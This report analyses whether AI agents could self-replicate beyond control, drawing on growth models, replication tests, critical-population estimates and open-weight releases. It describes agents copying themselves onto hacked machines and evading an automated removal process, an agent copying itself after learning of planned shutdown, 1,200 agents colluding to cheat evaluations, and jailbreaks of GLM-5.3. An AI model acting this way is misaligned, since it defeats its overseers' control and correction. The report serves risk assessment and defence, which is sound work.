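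A single escape that dies out is weak evidence that the reproduction number is below 1, because a small population can disappear by chance. This is much less likely once the population has reached a few dozen copies. Several escapes that died out would be better evidence, unless people stopped them through unusual effort.

A reproduction number below 1 does not guarantee safety either if new copies keep arriving from elsewhere. In the shrinking example above, the population loses a net 10 per cent or so per interval. If a company's authorised agents leaked ten new copies per interval, the stray population would settle at about 100 instead of vanishing. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that if the authorised population is itself expanding, the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even though each one leaves fewer than one successor on average. Cadotte also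 shows that a copy can inherit a change that removes its limits on copying, which could push that variant's reproduction number above 1.

### Tests of separate steps

Most of the evidence about AI agents concerns *q*, the chance of success. Early tests broke replication into steps and scored each one separately.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests by METR and defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, obtain computing power, install copies on new systems and change strategy when something fails. The definition does not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights, since they might already be available through a leak or theft by someone else.

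The researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each of them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to download a small model and retrain it on a rented server. When a model refused, a person edited its reply to make it continue, because the aim was to measure ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans but could not recover from setbacks, and one agent researched a stranger with the same name as its intended target. The researchers thought the failed tasks were considerably easier than replication in the real world, but warned that the results might not hold for the next generation of models.

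RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights and computing power, setting up a copy of a model and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it.

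As with the hundred-step intrusion, a model can score highly on each separate step and still have a low chance of completing them all. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would also have to avoid detection throughout.

According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7 per cent per try would be enough to score above 50 per cent. An agent could realistically make ten tries if failure had no consequences, but each real failure might alert someone.

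### Tests of a complete copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of copying in one run. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covers agents built on 32 models, nearly all downloadable, with ten trials per agent. Each agent received a login for a second, isolated computing environment and an instruction to replicate itself there. It had to transfer its weights and program, install missing software and start a copy that worked independently of the original.

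Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven of ten trials. One model that succeeded in three trials had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that their models could complete few of the steps in replication. Pan and colleagues argued that those tests had underestimated the models' abilities, partly because of the programs that connected the models to their tools. This is plausible, since weaker models did well with a different program, but the tasks were also different. In particular, the Fudan agents did not have to find or pay for a computer.

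A trial ended when the copy answered a greeting. This shows that the copy was running, but not that it could help make another copy, as a unit in Crawley and Tanaka's model must be able to do.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 report describes a test closer to survival, in which agents had to keep an online service running as demand changed, with no instruction to copy themselves. Some launched far more copies than they needed, while others stayed within their limits, and ability alone did not predict which agents would launch too many. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added an automated process that kept removing copies of the service. The process would also remove any replacements launched in the same place, so to succeed, an agent had to notice this and set up a separate installation elsewhere on the same group of computers.

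The test covered 21 versions of models released between 2024 and mid-2025. Eighteen launched extra copies in at least some trials, but only seven completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, completing the move in 70 per cent of trials without extended reasoning and 40 per cent with it. A model's ability to copy itself is a poor guide to whether it can persist. Several models that launched copies reliably never escaped the removal process, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash launched more than three copies in 80 per cent of trials but completed the move in only 20 per cent.

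### Copies that make copies

In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could both break into a second computer, which the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and install a working model on it. Agents based on downloadable models copied their own weights. Those based on Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights were on the companies' servers, so they installed the downloadable model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

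| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Among downloadable models, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs, while Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller model, succeeded in 33 per cent. More capable models have come out since, and the trend suggests they would do better on the same test.

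These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15 per cent and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7 per cent. These lower rates are more relevant to an agent whose training against hacking is intact. For a downloadable model, the higher rates are more relevant, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

The experiment also tested whether copies could continue the process. With the same downloadable model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The machines had different weaknesses, so the fall does not prove that the copies were worse than the original. In a stricter version, the agent had to start the next attempt without help from the researchers' software. Two of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy, as did one of 16 with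 another Qwen model. These results come closest to *q* as Crawley and Tanaka define it, but three successes are too few for a precise estimate.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The chain of copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could have continued. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run cannot show how often attempts would succeed.

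All the machines were easy targets because they had no monitoring or other layers of defence and stored login details in places where real systems rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and supplied machines with processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle to real spread.

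### The missing loss rate

The tests measure different parts of the growth equation, and none of them measures how quickly real defenders would remove copies.

| Test | Success (*q*) | Copies added (κ) | Losses (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 (Kinniment and colleagues) | Separate steps | Not measured | Not measured |
| RepliBench (AISI) | Separate steps | Not measured | Simplified tasks on keeping access |
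| Fudan University (Pan and colleagues) | Whole copy, with access provided | One, by design | A time limit instead |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (Liu and colleagues) | New copy within the same group of computers | Chosen by the agent | Imposed by an automated process |
| Palisade Research (Air and colleagues) | Whole copy, on a vulnerable machine | One, by design | None during the run |

The Fudan team set a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the size of the model. They compared this limit to the time before a human supervisor would notice an escape, but based it mainly on how long the files took to transfer. The Shanghai process removed copies on a schedule and only from the original installation, whereas a human defender would also look for the new installation. *SOCK* (2025), a five-task benchmark, grades models separately on replication and persistence. A persistence grade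 measures an agent's ability, but the loss rate also depends on who is looking for the agent and how hard they try.

A rough calculation shows how much this gap matters. Air and colleagues cite a security company's 2024 report in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy survives for ten days and succeeds against a third of the suitable machines it finds, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the laboratory. It would need to find only three suitable machines in those ten days to replace itself. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, so it would have enough time. If defenders removed each copy within a day, it would need to find three suitable machines in that day. If only one real machine in a hundred were as weak as those in the laboratory, it would have to try 300 machines in the same day.

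The answer therefore depends on how common suitable machines are and how long a copy survives, and nobody has measured either for AI agents. Ten days may be too long an estimate for survival, since a copy would keep an expensive processor busy and require the transfer of a very large file, making it easier to notice than an intruder that does neither. But such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so the machines best able to run a copy may also be where it would attract the least attention.

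The tests also provide little evidence about whether agents would try to spread without being told to. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task learned that people intended to shut it down and then copied itself without being instructed to. By contrast, Air and colleagues note that no model attempted this spontaneously in AISI's own evaluations up to 2025. An agent's inclination to spread matters less if someone deliberately releases it with instructions to do so, because the first copy can pass those instructions on, as the copies in the Palisade demonstration did.

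### Rogue replication and the cost of computing power

In 2024 METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a distinct type of threat. METR's 2023 work already contained the underlying idea that copies can earn money, through freelance work or crime, and pay for more copies. Kinniment and colleagues warned that evaluators of such a system would have to consider what it could do with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could also pay for better software or train more capable successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great harm.

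In this version of spread, an agent pays for new copies out of its earnings and doesn't need to break into anything. The spread could fail if copies are shut down before they earn enough to replace themselves. Suppose a copy costs $1.50 an hour to run, or about $1,100 a month, and earns $2 an hour. It has about $365 left each month. If a cloud company requires a month's rent in advance, the copy needs three months to pay for another. If the company closes such accounts after two months on average, the reproduction number is about 0.67 and the population shrinks. If accounts last six months, it is 2. Earnings matter even more. Doubling them to $4 an hour makes the surplus five times as large, so a copy can pay for another in only 18 days.

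Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, sees these costs as an important advantage for defenders. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at little continuing cost to its owner, but a swarm of AI agents also needs models and a great deal of computing power. Replying to Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet, Lee told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If the model is downloadable, nobody can cut it off, but the attackers have to pay for the computers.

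Agents that depend on one company's model are the easiest to shut down. Crawley and Tanaka's equation assumes that each unit faces its own constant risk of removal, but a company that recognised the agents' activity could disable all of them at once. Even a population with a reproduction number well above 1 could disappear within hours. To survive, the agents would have to hide among the company's ordinary customers, switch to another supplier or obtain model weights of their own.

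The cost of running a downloadable model depends heavily on its size. Air and colleagues put the price of renting hardware at $5 to $8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B, but only $1 to $2 for the smaller models. At those lower prices, a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and a million would cost $24 million to $48 million. A criminal group might be able to afford a thousand copies, but few companies have enough income to run a million. Cost is therefore more likely to prevent a vast population than one just large enough to do damage.

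Cost is also less of a barrier if the agents do not pay for computers. Criminals already hijack computers to create cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka regard as a precedent for agents that steal computing power. The Palisade copies ran on machines they had taken over, so the owner of each machine would have paid for the electricity and hardware. Lee's point about paying for computers does not apply to such agents, but they are limited by the small fraction of servers on the internet that have suitable processors. As agents occupied or competed for these servers, κ would fall, and growth would stop when additions no longer exceeded losses.

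Cloud companies could try to refuse suspicious customers, but AISI found that models did best at the stages that required obtaining money and computing power. Those tests were simplified, so they do not show that an agent could deceive a careful supplier. Still, if only some suppliers screened their customers, agents would mostly move to other suppliers rather than be prevented from renting computers.

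The amount of hardware a capable agent needs also varies. The most capable models may require specialised equipment, and an agent based on one would first have to steal or recreate its weights. But an agent could install a smaller model instead, as Claude and GPT agents did in the Palisade tests. The copies would be less capable than the agent that made them, and whether the spread continued would depend on how often they succeeded in copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B in 81 per cent of its runs, but that model copied itself in only 19 per cent of its own runs.

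Smaller models are improving quickly. Both small Qwen models that succeeded in the Palisade tests run on a single data-centre processor, and Air and colleagues expect models of that size to fit on high-end consumer hardware. In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which reports contained experiments that Cadotte describes as tests of steps towards that kind of spread. If capable agents could run on ordinary computers, they would have many more machines to use, and cloud companies would lose much of their power to stop them.

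## The number of agents as a threshold

Agents that spread independently multiply if each one's chance of success is above μ/κ, however many of them there are. Their number could matter if they cooperate. A large group that shares what it finds may manage something that a small group cannot, even though no single agent has become more capable. A company could then cross a threshold by running more copies of a model it had already tested and judged safe.

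### The strong Allee effect

Ecologists know this kind of threshold from animals and plants. In 1932 Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in groups than alone. Many species benefit from living near others of their kind. African wild dogs hunt in packs, meerkats share the work of watching for predators, and wind-pollinated plants need neighbours close enough for the pollen to reach.

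Ecologists call such a benefit an Allee effect. If the effect is weak, a small population still grows, but more slowly than a larger one. If it is strong, deaths exceed births below a critical number, and the population shrinks, which leaves the survivors even worse off, until none remain. Above that number, the population grows. One population can therefore die out while another of the same species, in an identical habitat, grows because it started slightly larger.

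Several groups of AI researchers have used ecological models. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of risk from them in *The Ecology of AI Risk*. Of these groups, only Crawley and Tanaka apply the strong Allee effect to AI agents.

### A critical population of agents

In the cooperative half of Crawley and Tanaka's model, all *N* agents make one joint attempt per interval to add units, and it succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds an average of κ units for each existing one, and the group loses a fraction μ of its units every interval, so the expected population grows if *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ. Independent agents need the same chance of success, but a cooperating group can reach it by getting bigger.

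To estimate how *p*(*N*) rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions:

1. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths to explore. Doubling the work therefore adds only a fixed amount of depth.
2. Each addition of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved.
3. Agents that explore different branches and pool their discoveries do useful work in proportion to their number.
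4. Each doubling of *N* therefore multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, 2^(−β).

The collaboration gain is β (beta), and a larger β means extra agents help more. The second step is a simplification that gives diminishing returns and does not follow from the properties of search trees.

If testers have measured the chance of success for a group of *n* agents, the chance for a larger group is

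*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*(*n*)) × (*N*/*n*)^(−β)

Setting this equal to μ/κ gives the size at which growth begins:

critical population = *n* × [(1 − *p*(*n*)) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory finds that 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of attempts. The required chance of success is 20 per cent. β is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of agents removes about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures.

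| Cooperating agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% |
| 256 | 18.3% |
| 463 | 20.0% |
| 1,024 | 22.2% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% |

The critical population is about 463. Suppose the required success rate is 20 per cent because half the agents are lost in each interval and each success adds 2.5 for every existing agent. A group of 100 would then shrink by about 10 per cent per interval, so the laboratory test of 16 agents would have shown only decline. A group of 10,000 would grow by more than 20 per cent per interval.

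The threshold also helps defenders. If 2,000 such agents were at large and defenders removed 1,900 of them at once, the remaining 100 would dwindle without further action. Cutting the agents' communications could have the same effect, since twenty isolated groups of 100 would each be below the critical size. Defenders would not have this advantage against independent agents, because any survivors would keep multiplying as fast as before.

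### Small errors, large differences

The formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, about 29 in the example, so small changes in the inputs have very large effects.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| No change | about 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | about 86 |
| Required chance is 30% instead of 20% | about 21,000 |
| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10% | about 244 |
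| 16 agents succeed 8% of the time instead of 10% | about 868 |

Measuring a 10 per cent success rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 860 trials. The laboratory could then say only that the critical population was probably between about 240 and 870, and even that range assumes it knew β and the required chance exactly.

β is no easier to measure. If it is 0.035, then 64 agents succeed 14.3 per cent of the time, and if it is 0.07, they succeed 18.3 per cent of the time. Those four percentage points separate a threshold of 463 agents from one of 86.

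### Evidence from large groups

Crawley and Tanaka cite several findings that each doubling of effort raises success by about the same amount. The UK's AI Security Institute found this pattern when it let models generate more text during simulated cyberattacks, and OpenAI found it on mathematics problems. But neither result isolates the effect of adding agents. OpenAI's graph, for example, doesn't show whether the extra computing power went into more agents or longer reasoning.

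The most direct evidence comes from *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research study in which Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild a complex program without internet access. The agents had no leader and chose their own tasks, using a shared workspace, messages and a common record of findings. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 per cent and 1,024 passed 55.1 per cent.

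Applying the formula for *p*(*N*) to these scores gives a β of about 0.06 up to 128 agents and about 0.04 from there to 1,024. In the example of the 16 agents, that decline would raise the critical population from about 110 to about 260. The average score over five programs rose less evenly, from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 per cent with eight, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128. Someone who had stopped at eight agents would have concluded that cooperation hardly mattered. This supports Crawley and Tanaka's warning about small tests but counts against their assumption that β is constant.

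Companies have already run much larger groups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents working at the same time proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. They reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in their work on the problem. Very large groups of agents can therefore cooperate usefully, although staff also steered these agents and passed on the best ideas from other groups. The result cannot be used to estimate β because nobody reported how a smaller group did on the same problem with the same help.

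Published tests related to hacking have used far fewer agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working attack on a known software flaw. The model scored 71.2 per cent alone and 74.3 per cent with four coordinated agents, and the largest group tested had 16. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results at five levels of reasoning effort and obtained β values from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, the critical population would be about 1,780 at the lowest value and 88 at the highest.

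Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict the model, since each curve rests on three points and many other curves would fit equally well. SEC-Bench Pro also doesn't test whether a group can add members to itself. The largest published deployment is about 625 times the size of the largest group in these tests, and even the unplanned group in the July incident had 1,200 members, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Crawley and Tanaka argue that nobody has collected the data that would settle the question, and they do not claim that present systems are near a threshold.

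### Relaxing the assumptions

The model has a critical population partly because it assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This assumption makes sense if the agents discover a method that each of them can use, such as exploiting a flaw found on many servers. It makes less sense if they break into a single data centre with room for 1,000 more agents. If a success always added 1,000 agents and half the group disappeared in each interval, the expected population in the example would settle at about 390, whether it started with 16 agents or 10,000. Cooperation would still help the agents, but their population would not take off.

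Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the group loses the same fraction of its members at any size. Large groups may be easier to notice, and a modest increase in detection would cancel the benefit of cooperation. In the example, each doubling adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of success. If each doubling also raised the losses by 5 percentage points, from 50 to 55 per cent and so on, the required chance would rise by 2 points as well, and the group would never reach it. If a large group overwhelmed the defenders instead, the threshold would be lower than the formula predicts.

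The effect of a shortage of computers depends on how many agents there are when it begins. If the number is well above the critical population, growth would start as predicted and stop at some ceiling. If there were only enough computers for 400 agents, the example group could never reach 463.

The model also holds the mix of agents constant. If agents added weaker models to the group, as Claude and GPT agents did in the Palisade tests, extra agents would help less than the formula implies.

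Communication is the assumption with the most evidence against it. Crawley and Tanaka work through three ways in which a growing group could lose efficiency:

- If useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents, in proportion to *N*^0.72, the critical population goes from 463 to about 1,714.
- If a bottleneck, such as one agent that has to check everything, makes useful work level off, the critical population is about 550. There is no critical population at all if β is below about 0.026, because the group's chance of success levels off before reaching 20 per cent.
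- If crowding eventually reduces the total amount of useful work, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Smaller and larger groups both shrink.

The exponent of 0.72 comes from how much text groups of agents produced on a web search test. On SEC-Bench Pro the exponent was 0.54, which would put the threshold at about 8,100. Text is a poor measure of useful work, however. Researchers who estimate β directly from groups of different sizes should not make this correction, because their estimate already includes the lost efficiency.

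Several experiments confirm that coordination adds overhead. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group of agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from about 103 to 187, but each task took more messages. Twenty agents based on o3, a more capable model, completed only about 73. Thomson Reuters describes a workshop paper from NTT Research and Harvard that suggests too many agents can overcrowd a task.

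*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a level of single-agent performance above which more agents are unlikely to help. This rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 per cent of checks on two software benchmarks. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), also found that coordination adds a lot of overhead on tasks that require many tools, as hacking does. However, the limit doesn't rule out a critical population, because in the dangerous case a single agent usually fails, and cooperation may still help when single-agent performance is that low.

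Even weak agents do not always gain from working together. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a team of agents scored 13 and 22 percentage points below a single agent in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. The tasks involved customers who revealed information one reply at a time, so the team could not divide the work in advance. An intrusion can be similar, since an attacker often has to complete one step to learn what the next one is. But a group can also divide a list of possible targets among its members with little coordination.

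Better tools can remove some of these limits. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A smaller team that first produced such a proof failed in its early attempts because the agents lost track of the project, and succeeded after moving to a platform built for this kind of mathematics. The 1,000 agents coordinated through a shared database instead. Each also had its own virtual machine, because more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart when memory, storage or processing power ran out. A rogue group would have to obtain and maintain similar infrastructure without attracting attention.

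A further problem is that the equation tracks only the average population. Independent successes and failures tend to even out in a large group, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for every agent at once. Suppose 1,000 agents have exactly the required 20 per cent chance of success. Success takes them to 3,000 and failure leaves 500, so the average is still 1,000. But if they make ten attempts at the same odds and succeed twice, which is the expected number, only about 35 agents remain. The average stays at 1,000 because a few lucky groups grow very large. A typical group therefore needs a better chance than the equation requires to avoid shrinking, unless each attempt changes its size only slightly.

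### Ecological red teaming and population pacing

Red teaming means attacking a system, or having it attempt harmful tasks, to find its weaknesses. Researchers have done this with groups of agents, including a Microsoft Research network of more than a hundred, but they kept the number of agents fixed. Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red teaming, which would test whether a population of agents could grow. Testers would measure how the success rate of hacking or escape attempts changes with the size of the group. They would also estimate how many new agents could run on the computers the group captured, and how quickly defenders would shut down unauthorised agents.

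Their other proposal, population pacing, is that companies increase the number of agents gradually and stay below the estimated critical population. Companies would first run each larger group in a controlled environment and share the results with those who oversee them. They would also have to repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 per cent, the critical population in the example would drop from 463 to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka present population pacing as an addition to Amodei's plan to slow the growth of capabilities.

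Testing larger groups directly is a sound way to avoid extrapolating from 16 agents to 10,000, but a precise limit on the number of agents is harder to justify. If the estimates ran from 88 to 1,780, a cautious company would have to choose the lower figure, which is far smaller than groups already in use. The loss rate is also hard to measure in a laboratory because it depends on defenders elsewhere. Tests with thousands of agents are expensive, as Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge.

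The total number of agents may not be the best quantity to limit, since only agents that cooperate in spreading count towards the critical population. A company could run 10,000 agents in a hundred groups with no way to contact one another. When a task needs a single large group, the company can control the channels between its members. In Anthropic's experiment, all traffic to the shared database passed through one gateway, and software checked every command before it ran. Such measures work only on the company's own computers. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can connect as many copies as their hardware can run.

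## Model weights that cannot be recalled

If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the developer loses control over how many copies run and who uses them. Either event immediately ends the developer's containment of the model, even if the model has modest abilities and never tries to escape.

### Why nobody can take back the copies

The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives their full size as 1,508 gigabytes. Downloading them at one gigabit per second takes about three hours and 20 minutes. Z.ai can't trace downloaded copies or switch them off.

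Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, can watch for misuse, improve their filters, ban users and withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight (downloadable) models permanently give up those options. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of training GLM-5.3 not to refuse requests at about $1,200.

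Many attackers would not need to spend the money. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also got past refusals by another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, asking again a few times was enough to make it comply.

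Z.ai's licence requires very large companies to pass a safety review before they sell access to GLM-5.3. The licence could support a lawsuit against a company that ignored it, but it cannot disable a copy of the model, and criminals have little reason to obey it.

Stealing a model's weights has some of the same effects as publishing them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief might keep the weights secret, in which case far fewer people could misuse them than after publication. But the developer might never notice the theft, and police who seized the thief's computers could not be sure they had every copy. The stolen model could also be more capable than any the developer has released.

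### When an irreversible release becomes dangerous

An irreversible release matters little if the model is harmless, so the threshold is crossed when a dangerous ability becomes available in weights that many people can run. When that happens depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, how fast the cost of the ability falls, and what hardware it needs.

Tests at release can underestimate a model's danger, because other people can keep training it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the model underlying GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. By Z.ai's figures, this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the starting point for this training, though few people have Z.ai's skill and computing power.

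Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones run from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its broad index of ability between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

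Open models also do the same work more cheaply. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open model released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

Hardware is a greater obstacle. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the files but makes the model somewhat worse. A 467-gigabyte version just fits in the memory of an Apple desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. The smallest version is 217 gigabytes, but it loses much more quality.

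Smaller models are catching up with the best ones. In the Palisade tests, Air and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters failed to copy itself in all 25 runs. Its successor, with the same size and hardware, succeeded in 4 of 31. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

### From Mythos Preview to a home computer

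Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release.

| Date | Event | Who could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selects |
| 14 August 2026 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | Z.ai and selected security partners |
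| 28 August 2026 | Z.ai publishes the weights | Anyone with a large server or, with some loss of quality, a €10,000 desktop |
| April to July 2027 (projection) | A smaller open model matches Mythos Preview | Anyone with a good consumer graphics card |

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The evidence that the two models are equally capable comes mainly from Anthropic's tests. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

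Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it in October or November. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

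The last row of the table extrapolates from Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards, which gives a date of April 2027, one year after the announcement. Open models have trailed by two or three months more in hacking than in general ability, which would move the date to June or July. The projection could be wrong if hacking depends more on a model's size than other abilities do.

### Who gets the stronger systems first

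Pilz and colleagues explain why an AI ability spreads even if nobody publishes or steals any weights. Better hardware increases the number of arithmetic operations a developer can buy with a given sum, and better algorithms increase the performance those operations produce. An investment of any size therefore yields more performance over time.

Falling training costs have two effects. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. For example, training a system to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The richest developers also move ahead because they get more performance for the same money, which is called the performance effect.

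Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and that price falls tenfold every two years. A company that can spend $10 million will be able to train one in four years. By then, the leader's $1 billion will buy training that would cost $100 billion today, and if the leader spends more each year, its advantage will be larger still. But if somebody publishes the weights today, the smaller company gets the ability immediately and pays only for the hardware to run the model.

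The performance effect can help defenders, because a company with the best model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues see several limits to this. A developer may not discover everything its model can do before others gain access. The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which better models are hardly more useful. And some fields may favour attackers, so that even a very capable model could not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

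Even if defenders have the better model first, users remain at risk when fixes reach them slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so defenders who find flaws faster can increase the danger unless they also shorten the delay before users are protected.

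### The dispute over marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do with other tools. KIberblick argues that this risk is smaller than headlines about GLM-5.3 suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it, and that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

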